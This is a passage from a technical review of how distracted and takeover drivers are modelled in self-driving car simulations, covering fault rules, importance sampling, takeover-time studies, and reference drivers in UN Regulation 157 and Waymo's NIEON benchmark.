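Comparing several self-driving systems in the same traffic would help show which crashes were avoidable, since a crash that one system avoids was avoidable. In traffic that mixed three driving styles, two of which included distraction, InterFuser's score fell by 36.9% and the scores of five other systems fell by 22 to 29%. These figures suggest that InterFuser had some room for improvement, but could also mean that the traffic was too hostile for any of the systems. Li and colleagues tested only InterFuser in purely distracted traffic.

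Many benchmarks assign fault to try to separate collisions caused by the self-driving car from those caused by other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), for example, reports at-fault collisions for several planners (software that chooses a car's path) in several types of simulated traffic. Under a common rule, a car is at fault if its front hits another vehicle but not if another vehicle hits it from behind.

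That rule would excuse too much here. Suppose the two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second with a 1.5-second headway, and the self-driving car is in front. The driver behind is on the phone, takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the self-driving car also brakes at 6, the driver behind hits it while closing at about 43 km/h. If it brakes at 4, the driver behind stops about 13 metres short. The gentler stop takes 78 metres instead of 52, so the crash reveals a weakness in the self-driving car if it could have seen the queue in time to use the extra 26 metres. A researcher could test this by rerunning the event with earlier, gentler braking.

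Replayed traffic unintentionally creates a similar problem, because a replayed car behind the car under test doesn't react to it, much like a distracted driver. *AETHER* (2026), which describes a new simulation testbed, finds that replay tests systematically count collisions caused by the simulation as the planner's fault.

### Weighting crashes by how often they would happen

Tests can still use far more distraction than real roads have, as long as the researchers correct for it afterwards. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely its circumstances are in real traffic compared with the test:

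$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, and $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The lapses in run $i$ have probability $p_i$ in real traffic and $q_i$ in the test. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

As an invented example, suppose a self-driving car brakes hard 1,000 times in simulation, and the driver behind is looking away in half of those events. On real roads, the driver behind would be looking away in only 2% of such events.

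| Driver behind | Crashes in the test | Weight | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away | 200 of 500 | 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 | 8.0 |
| Watching the road | 1 of 500 | 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96 | 2.0 |

The raw crash rate is 20%, but the weighted rate is 1%. The one crash with an attentive driver contributes a fifth of the total, so a researcher who looked only at distracted drivers would miss that share of the risk. Multiplying the weighted rate by the number of times the car brakes hard per kilometre gives crashes per kilometre, which can be compared with real crash data.

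HDSim's results cannot be weighted this way. Nobody can calculate $q_i$ without the unit of the rate or the length of the lapses, and $p_i$ is practically zero for a street full of distracted drivers.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test in which background vehicles make human errors with set probabilities. The method calculates how likely each test run would be in natural traffic. To choose the error probabilities, it starts from studies of crash causes and scales each probability until the mix of simulated crash types is close to the real one.

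The scaling assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. That is reasonable for rare, separate errors, but less so when two drivers are distracted at once. Researchers also can't tell from crash statistics whether the simulated lapses are the right length, because frequent short lapses and rare long ones can produce the same number of crashes. A self-driving car that can handle a driver looking away for one second but not four would perform very differently in the two cases.

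$p_i$ is hard to estimate even with good data on phone use. Drivers rarely look away when they are closing on the car ahead, so the share of driving time they spend looking at a phone probably overstates how often they are looking away when the car ahead brakes.

### Distracted traffic in Shanghai

Zhu and Yue (2024), in *Simulation-Oriented Analysis and Modeling of Distracted Driving*, derived both the frequency and the effect of distraction from real traffic, using a naturalistic driving study of 50 Shanghai drivers who covered 200,000 kilometres in 7,400 hours. Zhu and Yue extracted 772 events in which a distracted driver was following another car.

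Distraction enters the IDM in three places:

$$\dot v(t+\tau) = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s+\lambda}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The driver responds $\tau$ seconds late and misjudges the gap by $\lambda$. The driver also misjudges the closing speed by $\theta$, which changes the desired gap $s^*$. The program draws all three values from probability distributions, with separate distributions for light expressway traffic, heavy expressway traffic and surface roads.

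On average, the model matched the recorded gaps 7% better than the plain IDM. That is a modest gain for adding three quantities, each with its own distribution, especially since Zhu and Yue calibrated and validated the model on the same 772 events. They also did not fit the model to attentive driving, so the fitted delays might not be due to distraction.

They then simulated a 5.4-kilometre stretch of road in Shanghai with 15, 20 or 25% of drivers distracted. As the share rose, average speed fell and speeds varied more. The proportion of situations with a time to collision below one second also rose, reaching 8.6% when 25% of drivers were distracted. They did not run the simulation without distracted drivers, so the results show the effect of increasing distraction but not its total effect.

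The direction of these findings is believable, but the amount of danger is less believable because of how the researchers selected the events. They first looked for car-following that already seemed abnormal, such as a growing gap, an unexpectedly small one or unsteady steering, and then checked the video for distraction, so the data excluded drivers who used a phone but followed normally.

These disruptive events were rare. The fitted time between them averages about 7,700, which must be in seconds to make sense. That is just over two hours, and most events lasted 10 to 30 seconds, so drivers spent well under 1% of their time in them. The simulation's figure of 15 to 25% of drivers comes from an observational study in England that counted drivers doing anything distracting. The simulation gives that many drivers the Shanghai drivers' worst moments, so it combines the frequency of mild distraction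 with the effects of severe distraction.

Most of the fitted reaction times average between 1.6 and 3.3 seconds, while the fitted preferred headways are between 0.14 and 1.2 seconds. If the car ahead brakes to a stop and both cars brake equally hard, a driver whose reaction time is longer than the headway always hits it. Zhu and Yue acknowledge that their drivers take no evasive action and that the simulation probably overstates conflicts as a result.

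In a check against 360 recorded pairs of cars, the simulation run with 15% distracted drivers came closest to the recordings. But 8.1% of the recorded situations supposedly had a time to collision below one second, while only 1.9% were between one and two seconds. These figures look doubtful because ordinary traffic is hardly ever within a second of a crash, and two cars on a collision course normally pass through the one-to-two-second range first. Faulty radar readings could explain them, so the match is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

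### Open driver models and prompted drivers in 2026

With most of the recent testing software, users still have to model distraction themselves. In *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) released an open driver model that runs in the simulators CARLA, OpenPASS and CarMaker. It follows cars with a modified IDM and steers with Salvucci's two-point method. Users can set its speed, headway and lane position, but the abilities listed in the paper do not include lapses. A separate layer interprets the surroundings before the driver reacts, and it would be a natural place to withhold information while the driver glances away from the road. A lapse added there would work in all three simulators.

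*LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark for cars that receive warnings, uses background traffic that follows the rules and creates hazards with separate, scripted vehicles. It also removes unrelated cars from the road ahead so they can't disrupt the planned event. This makes it easier to tell why a test went wrong, but the car under test never has to deal with an ordinary driver whose attention lapses at a random moment.

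In *ECoSim* (2026), a user can write a text prompt that makes a vehicle slow down between the fifth and sixth seconds of a run. To simulate a driver who is texting, the user would have to work out in advance how late that driver should brake. If the car under test then behaved differently than expected, the timing might no longer make sense.

Other systems let a language model drive. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), language models choose manoeuvres for road users while researchers test a planner. The car under test can honk, and the simulator passes the sound to nearby drivers, so a researcher could study whether honking ends a driver's lapse of attention in time. The simulation is slow, and one full evaluation with up to 16 language-model agents running at once took 15.1 hours.

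A language model instructed to drive as if distracted still receives the full scene, including events a distracted driver would miss, such as a car braking. It may exaggerate the distraction, or react as an attentive driver would despite the instruction. HDSim avoids this by changing what the simulated driver sees.

*VehicleArena* (2026) offers another way to simulate distraction, perhaps unintentionally. Its language-model drivers can be given a role in their prompt, but they also decide when to look at the traffic again, and their last speed command applies until they change it. A researcher could impose a two-second gap between looks. This would resemble the repeated actions in HMIway-env, but the driver would receive no new information during the gap.

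The car under test can also prevent a planned conflict by slowing down or changing lane before the distracted driver becomes a threat. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) adjusts the other vehicles during the run so that the conflict still happens. For a distracted driver, this would mean timing the glance at the phone to coincide with the car ahead braking. This finds dangerous situations efficiently, but real drivers do not time their glances to create conflicts. A crash rate from such a test would need a correction for every adjustment as well as for the lapse itself.

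## Drivers taking back control from automation

The simulated drivers described so far are already driving when their attention lapses. Someone who has been reading while the car drove itself has to take over without a recent picture of the traffic, possibly with a book in their hands and their feet away from the pedals. Adding a delay to a model of normal driving accounts for only some of these disadvantages.

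How far a driver may disengage depends on the automation's SAE level. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on a display. The time budget is the time from the request until the automation reaches its limit, such as a blocked lane.

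*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) describes three processes that start at the takeover request and run at the same time. The driver's hands and feet return to the controls, their eyes return to the road, and they work out what is happening and what to do. Any of these can finish last. A driver who is eating, for example, may decide to brake before putting the food down.

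Drivers can take much longer to regain good control. In an experiment by Merat and colleagues, described in the review, the automation switched itself off once drivers had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilize it.

### Takeover time and takeover quality

Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers commonly count an input as deliberate if the driver steers by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Some instead measure to the moment the driver's hands touch the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) argues against this because returning the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about the same time across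 situations.

Takeover quality is how well a person drives after taking back control, and it has no standard measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, including crashes, lane position, harsh acceleration and the shortest time to collision. Some of these conflict. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly can keep a long time to collision but score badly on another measure.

A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly afterwards, but a simulation that modelled only takeover time would rate that driver highly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver in a simulator who had eight seconds' warning of roadworks and took control after about one. The driver braked, went straight on for a while and then moved into the next lane, where a car coming up from behind hit them 9.4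 seconds after the takeover. They had averaged about 56 km/h since taking over, while nearby traffic normally travelled at 80 km/h.

### What changes takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Their 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The table gives the average differences between pairs of conditions within the same study, which are better evidence of cause than differences between studies.

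| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Request with sound instead of visual only | −1.41 s |

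The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies.

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover far more than looking at one. McDonald and colleagues suggest that drivers first have to find a safe place for the device and then move it there. Simulating a driver who has been holding a phone therefore requires adding time to put it down, as well as withholding visual information.

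Drivers with a larger time budget can look around before acting, so their longer takeover times do not mean that early warnings slow their reactions. McDonald and colleagues fitted a line to the studies in their review and found that each extra second of budget added about 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. This is similar to the 0.2 to 0.3 seconds found in rear-end emergencies in ordinary driving. They conclude that existing braking and steering models may also work for takeovers, although drivers generally respond later after automated driving.

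Newer experiments suggest that the line relating takeover time to time budget should not be extrapolated too far. In a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. The line predicts an increase of 3.2 seconds from the shortest budget to the longest, but the actual increase was about one second. In 2022, Huang and Pitts found almost no difference in takeover time between budgets of four and seven seconds.

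Participants in takeover experiments often take over many times in one session, whereas a car owner may go months without a request. Because practice shortens takeover times, averages from these experiments are probably too short for simulating a first takeover. Practice also improves takeover quality, and McDonald and colleagues report that crashes become less likely with repetition.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn of this problem in the meta-analysis, since collisions come from the outliers. In one study in the 2026 review, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 needed more than seven seconds, a common time budget in experiments.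 These drivers were under little time pressure, so some could probably have been quicker.

Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread of times, with a correlation of 0.82. A simulation that lengthens the average for drivers using a handheld phone should therefore widen the distribution too, instead of adding the same 1.33 seconds to every driver's takeover time.

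### Conversation and the choice of what to do

Tasks that occupy the mind but not the eyes had no significant effect on takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' statistical model. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers in light, medium or heavy traffic played twenty questions, which Liang and colleagues list as a phone conversation. The game changed the average takeover time by 0.15 seconds overall, and by between −0.16 and +0.38 seconds across the two age groups and three traffic levels. Going from light to medium traffic added 0.63 to 1 second.

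McDonald and colleagues list this experiment and another with the same game among those that found no significant effect on takeover time. In both experiments, however, the game affected the quality of the takeover, as drivers with a task came closer to a collision than drivers without one.

The cognitive control hypothesis is a plausible explanation. A takeover request is hard to miss and has only one meaning, so a driver can obey it with little thought. Deciding whether to brake or change lanes in busy traffic takes deliberate effort. A simulated driver who has been talking should therefore take control at roughly the normal time but sometimes make a bad choice, such as moving into an occupied lane.

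The evidence does not yet show whether drivers with a secondary task choose the wrong response or respond too late. They tend to brake instead of steering, which they may do to gain time to think or because they started too late to steer. McDonald and colleagues suggest fitting a model of each explanation to the same recordings, and consider accumulator models promising for this work.

### Three limits on the simulated driver

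Most of a takeover comes after the driver's first input. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended time budgets left an average of six seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Sun and colleagues model this later phase, which starts when the driver presses the brake and the automation disengages. Their simulated driver is trained by reinforcement learning and has three limitations.

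The first is noisy vision. The driver misjudges the distance $r$ to each surrounding car by a random error whose standard deviation is

$$\sigma(r) = \min\left(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + (kr)^2},\ \sigma_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the error at close range and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest error allowed. The program sets $k$ so that the error reaches its maximum at 150 metres. With $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ metres and $\sigma_{\max} = 5$ metres, the typical error at 37.5 metres is 1.3 metres. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining noisy measurements over time, then smooths the estimates.

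The formula as written adds a new error at each step, so the filter can average much of the error away. In Treiber and colleagues' Human Driver Model, a misjudgement instead fades over about 20 seconds. That kind of lasting error might better represent a driver who has just looked up from a book and badly misjudged a car.

The second limitation is looming aversion, a dislike of closing in on the car ahead. At every step while the gap is closing, the driver loses reward:

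$$R_{\text{looming}} = -c\,\tanh\left(\frac{1}{\hat\tau}\right)$$

$\hat\tau$ is the driver's estimate of the time until the cars meet, in seconds, and $c$ sets the strength of the aversion, from 0 to 10. When $\hat\tau$ is 5, the driver loses about 0.2 points per step if $c = 1$ and 2 points if $c = 10$. Driving along the middle of a lane at 25 metres per second earns about 1 point per step. A crash carries a penalty of 8 points and also forfeits the 100 points for reaching the destination. A driver with $c = 10$ thus loses as much in 0.4 seconds of closing in as from the crash penalty, so the top of the range seems to describe panic more than caution.

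The third is an action queue, which delays steering and pedal commands by $d$ steps of 0.1 seconds, where $d$ ranges from 0 to 20 (a maximum of two seconds). The commands set wheel and pedal positions, so a late one cannot trigger an extra lane change.

### One policy for many drivers

Sun and colleagues trained the policy on straight motorways in two phases of 50 million steps, each equal to about 58 days of driving. In the first phase, the driver had no limitations and traffic gradually became denser. In the second, they switched the limitations on and drew new values every half second: $c$ from 0 to 10, $\sigma_0$ from 0 to 1 metre, $\sigma_{\max}$ from 0 to 5 metres and $d$ from 0 to 20 steps.

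The policy takes these four values as input along with its observations of the traffic, so the same network can simulate a calm driver with a short delay or a frightened driver with a long delay without retraining.

This is efficient, but it lets the policy learn to compensate for the delay, which a person who has just put down a book may not do. The policy probably compensates only partly, because the inputs the researchers list do not appear to include the commands still waiting in the queue.

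Drawing new values every half second also means that the policy gets little training with sustained long delays. Under the published formula, the car carries out whichever command is $d$ steps old at that moment, so a two-second delay is usually replaced by a shorter one before any command has waited two seconds.

### Inferring the limits from what the driver does

To apply the model to a real person, Sun and colleagues work backwards from the car's movements with a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses and favours those that fit the evidence. It starts with 20 guesses, each a complete set of the four values, and repeats the following every tenth of a second:

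1. Shift every guess by a small random amount, since the driver's state may be changing.
2. For each guess, simulate the last half second and compare the result with what the car really did.
3. Give more weight to the guesses that came closest. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, replace the poor ones with copies of the good ones.
4. Average the guesses, and use the result to simulate the next three seconds and check for a crash.

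They tested this on 41 people aged 20 to 35, with an average age of 23, who sat in a real car cabin surrounded by a screen. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h until roadworks blocked its lane, and the participant had to brake and move right into slower traffic. Before each takeover request, the participant was watching the road, watching a video on a tablet, playing the puzzle game 2048 on a phone, or reading a printed book. Warnings came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead, in eight designs that varied the sound, the display and the wording. Each participant took over 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers.

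The researchers analysed 200 collisions, which they describe as 57.3% of the total. That implies about 349 collisions, with more than one takeover in four ending in a collision. That rate is very high for alert young adults who had repeatedly met the same kind of roadworks, so the scenario was probably much harder than an ordinary takeover.

### How early the model warned of a crash

The table shows the share of the 200 collisions that each method predicted in time. One comparison method assumes that every car keeps its speed and direction. The other uses a simulated driver without the three limitations.

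| Warning before the collision | Adaptive model | Driver without limitations | Constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 s | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

These differences are large, but every episode in the test ended in a collision, so a system that sounded the alarm at every takeover would have scored 100%. Because the score uses the first warning, even a false alarm several seconds too early would count as a success. A simulated driver with poor vision and slow reactions also crashes more often than a perfect one, so some of the model's advantage may come simply from predicting more crashes. Running the model on the 963 or so takeovers without a collision would show how often it gives false alarms.

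The comparison also cannot show that adapting to each driver helps. To test that, Sun and colleagues would need a third simulated driver with the same three limitations fixed at average values. If it predicted nearly as many collisions as the adapted driver, the particle filter would be adding little.

Their figures for prediction error come from a single episode, the crash described earlier. Four seconds after the takeover, the typical error over the next three seconds had settled within 3 metres for position and 1 metre per second for speed. The model first predicted the crash 2.6 seconds before it happened, 0.8 seconds earlier than the driver without limitations did. The position figure does not separate error along the road, where 3 metres matters little, from error across it, where 3 metres is most of a lane's width.

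### The match with eye tracking

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the inferred values changed along with the drivers' eye behavior. For each value, they looked for unusual eye behavior during the periods when the value was in the top 10% for that session. For the two noise values, the signs were scattered or unusually narrow gaze and brief fixations. For looming aversion, they were fast eye movements and sudden changes in pupil size.

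On average, more than 75% of the high-noise periods and about 66% of the high-aversion periods overlapped with unusual eye movements. But roughly half of the unusual eye-movement periods compared with noise, and 40% of those compared with aversion, had no matching period in the model.

Many of the overlaps could be due to chance. The researchers counted gaze as unusual when its spread was in the lowest 10% or highest 25% of the session, which covers 35% of the time by definition, and their other measures add more. They counted any overlap as a match, however brief. They do not report shifting the eye recordings by several seconds and counting again, which would show how many matches occur by chance.

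### Is the inferred delay really a delay?

The eye-tracking comparison left out the action delay, so the case for treating it as a mental quantity depends mostly on the one crash. In that crash, the inferred delay was high just after the takeover, when the driver made no input for a second. It rose again before the collision, when the driver pressed the accelerator only lightly. Sun and colleagues interpret both high values as the driver being slow to act on what they perceived.

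The same movements could have causes other than a delay. The driver may have spent the first second deliberately looking around. Or they may not have noticed the car behind before the collision, in which case they had no reason to accelerate and were not slow to react. The model represents everything a driver does with only four values, and the particle filter raises the delay whenever that improves the fit.

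The filter also seems poorly suited to measuring long delays. It scores each guess on half a second of driving. If the delay is longer than that, the simulated driver's decisions don't reach the car before the half second ends, and the car's path depends on commands already in the queue. The researchers do not explain how they fill the queue at the start of each short simulation. If they fill it the same way for every guess, delays of 0.6 and 2 seconds produce identical paths, so the filter cannot distinguish between them.

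The value can still be useful for predicting crashes, but these issues matter more when deciding how to help the driver. Sun and colleagues suggest that the car could briefly keep control or prepare the brakes when the delay grows. A warning about the car behind would be more helpful to a driver who has not seen it.

The researchers could test the inferred delay directly by adding a half-second lag to the simulator's pedals and wheel and checking whether the inferred delay rises by the same amount. They could also check whether the delay differs between people who had been reading, playing, watching a video or watching the road. They compared the four tasks only on how well the model matched the eye tracking, and found little difference.

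The model starts only once the driver has pressed the brake, when the book or phone is probably already out of the way, so even a perfectly measured delay would not be the takeover time. To simulate a whole takeover, a programmer would first have to sample a takeover time that suits the task and the time budget, and then use a model like this one to simulate the driving that follows.

### Do distracted drivers use automation more?

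A simulation of takeovers also needs a rule for when drivers switch automation on. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested whether mental load changes when they do so. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, while the driver steers.

In a driving simulator, 29 people drove the same route through a small town and along a motorway six times, for about eight minutes each time. They drove in three levels of traffic, once at each level while answering sums such as 83 + 42 aloud and once without the sums. They could use the cruise control as they liked, and the table shows the share of driving time they had it on.

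| Traffic | Without sums | With sums |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| Heavier | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Heavier, with roadworks | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The averages across all traffic levels were 48.4% without sums and 48.3% with them. Drivers used the system significantly less with roadworks than in light traffic, but mental load did not significantly affect how long they used it or how often they switched it on.

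With roadworks, drivers' agreement that it was "complicated to drive safely" rose from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had sums to do. Some said they used cruise control to help them cope, while others found it hard to switch on when distracted, so the unchanged average could hide opposite effects on different drivers. The sums also made drivers hold a steadier position in the lane, as in earlier studies of mental load.

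With the cruise control on, pressing the brake neither slowed the car nor switched the system off, so drivers had to use a button on the steering wheel. This limits how well the results apply to real cars. It may have discouraged drivers from using cruise control where they expected to brake, and it makes the study a poor guide to how people take back control in a hurry.

A reasonable starting point for simulating a driver who is talking is to make cruise-control use depend on traffic but not on the conversation. This assumption would be harder to defend for a driver who wants to text, because texting occupies the eyes and hands, unlike mental arithmetic.

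## Attentive reference drivers used to judge self-driving cars

A reference driver is a model of a driver whose attention never lapses. Regulators and manufacturers use it to decide which crashes a self-driving car should have avoided. They put the model in the car's place, replay the conflict and see whether the model crashes. The result depends on how soon the model responds and how hard it brakes, and the published models differ on both.

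### The "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, issued by the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h. It forbids these systems to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Authorities can use two models of a competent and careful human driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. In both models, the driver brakes but never steers.

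The regulation's "performance model 1" uses fixed delays. When a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

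"Performance model 2" predicts whether the other car's sideways and forward movement will bring the two cars together, and starts braking 0.75 seconds after it detects a risk. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared if the gap is uncomfortably short, and at up to 6 if a crash is close.

The fixed-delay model responds to a braking car ahead 1.15 seconds after that car's deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared, regardless of headway. For drivers without mental load, Engström's formula gives an average response time of 0.73 seconds at a one-second headway and 1.62 seconds at a three-second headway. The model is therefore slower than typical attentive drivers in urgent situations and faster in less urgent ones.

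These values come from 2023 amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a further supplement based on 2025 proposals has been adopted, so the current text may differ.

### One cut-in, worked through

An automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second. In the next lane, 21 metres ahead, a car doing 15 metres per second starts to drift across at 1 metre per second. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8 metres. The fixed-delay model handles this as follows:

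- After 0.375 seconds, the other car leaves the zone of normal wandering and the clock starts.
- After 0.775 seconds, the model recognises the risk.
- After 1.525 seconds, it starts to brake. The gap has already shrunk by about 15 metres.
- The gap would have to shrink by another 9.5 metres before the two speeds matched, but fewer than 6 metres are left. The model hits the other car while closing at about 27 km/h.

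The model needs a starting gap of about 25 metres to avoid the crash, so by its standard this crash is unpreventable and the automated car is allowed to have it too. The anticipating model detects the risk as soon as the sideways movement starts and begins braking after 0.75 seconds. It brakes less hard but needs a starting gap of only about 18 metres, so it avoids the crash.

The regulation also has a separate, binding rule for cut-ins. The system has to avoid the collision if the time to collision exceeds

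$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The other car must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In this example, the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 23 metres. The automated car could therefore crash from 21 metres without breaking the cut-in rule, even though one of the regulation's own model drivers would have avoided the crash.

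### Do the regulation's drivers behave like people?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 recordings. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked in time. They removed the driver's braking, as in Bärgman and colleagues' glance replays, and used each model to determine when to brake instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

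| | Fixed-delay model | Anticipating model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Median timing against the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share of those events in which it braked later | 79% | 26% |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The three crashes all involved a car moving sideways fast. The fixed-delay model applies the same delay to a sudden swerve as to a slow drift, and Olleja and colleagues attribute its failures to this lack of adjustment for urgency. They conclude that the model is neither competent nor careful.

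The anticipating model has the opposite fault: it brakes too early. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that an overly careful driver makes an automated car less useful as transport. Such a driver can also be an unfair benchmark. It may avoid a crash only because it had already braked for a harmless wobble that a sensible person would have ignored, and the automated car then fails for not having done the same.

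Two-thirds of the human drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was probably no safer than average. If so, a careful driver should have braked earlier than these people did, and the fixed-delay model would lag a careful driver by even more than it lagged them.

Two features of the study, however, put the model at a disadvantage. Every event was one that the human had survived, so the models could equal the human crash record but not beat it. A driver who reacted just in time might have crashed on another day. The researchers also counted the human response as starting at a deceleration of only 0.2 metres per second squared, which a driver can produce by lifting off the accelerator. Some of the half-second difference may therefore be the time it takes to move a foot to the brake. Neither feature explains why all three crashes happened in fast cut-ins.

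### NIEON: starting the clock at the surprise

Waymo's earlier reference driver, NIEON, does take urgency into account. NIEON stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict," and Waymo (2022) introduced it as an ideal state of human driving.

A laboratory test of response time has an obvious starting point, such as a light coming on. Real traffic conflicts often have no such point, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out. A car drifting towards the lane marking could be wandering or cutting in, and a driver watching it becomes sure only gradually. NIEON therefore measures response time from the moment the evidence first contradicts what the driver expected.

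For each type of conflict, Waymo defines an initial belief ("that car will stay in its lane") and a surprising alternative ("that car is coming into mine"). Annotators follow written rules to mark the time $T_1$, when surprising evidence first appears, and $T_2$, when it is complete. The response time is then a straight-line function of the ramp-up time between them:

$$RT = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(T_2 - T_1)$$

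Waymo fits a line relating response time to ramp-up time, using crashes and near-crashes from naturalistic driving in which the drivers were watching the road. Drivers respond faster to a sudden swerve, which has a short ramp-up, than to a slow drift.

Changing the intercept, $\beta_0$, makes the benchmark stricter or more lenient. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo uses a larger intercept, and so a slower reference driver, for conflicts with vehicles than for those with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. In the cut-in example, each extra tenth of a second of response time would add a metre to the gap below which a crash counts as excusable.

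NIEON also brakes harder than the regulation's models, reaching 8.3 metres per second squared in under 0.3 seconds, and it can swerve. For each conflict, Waymo simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and discards swerves that leave the road or hit something beside it.

### Sixteen conflicts in Arizona

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the NIEON reference driver with Waymo's automated driving system. SAE International scheduled the paper for publication in April 2026. All four authors worked for Waymo, which also made NIEON and the simulator.

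Waymo started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing what the reconstructions were for. Waymo then put its simulated car in place of the drivers involved, leaving out heavy vehicles, motorcycles, fast roads and places its maps did not cover. The comparison with NIEON uses 16 cases in which someone else did something unexpected and the Waymo car had to brake or steer urgently. It excludes cases in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

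| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The Waymo car avoided only two more collisions than NIEON, twelve compared with ten. If the car's twelve included all ten that NIEON avoided, the difference comes from two conflicts in which only the car avoided a collision. Even if chance decided which of them did better in each conflict, the same one would do better in both half the time. The injury figures are more informative because they also reflect how severe the remaining crashes were, and the car left less than half as much injury risk as NIEON did.

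Scanlon and colleagues add that the car's response led to a lower injury risk than NIEON's in every simulated event. This can't be true of all 16 events, because both must have avoided the collision in at least six, where their risk would be the same. The claim presumably covers only the other events.

Before each conflict, NIEON drives at the same speed and in the same position as the Waymo car did. This isolates the emergency response, but NIEON also repeats any mistake the car made beforehand. If an automated car followed too closely, its reference driver would too, and might also crash.

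In the cut-in example, if the automated car had slowed from 25 to 20 metres per second before the other car moved across, the fixed-delay model would need a starting gap of about 11 metres instead of 25. No plausible improvement in response time would help as much. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about virtual testing in general in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*. They say it centres on collision avoidance and neglects the rest of good driving.

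### A reference driver that keeps changing its plan

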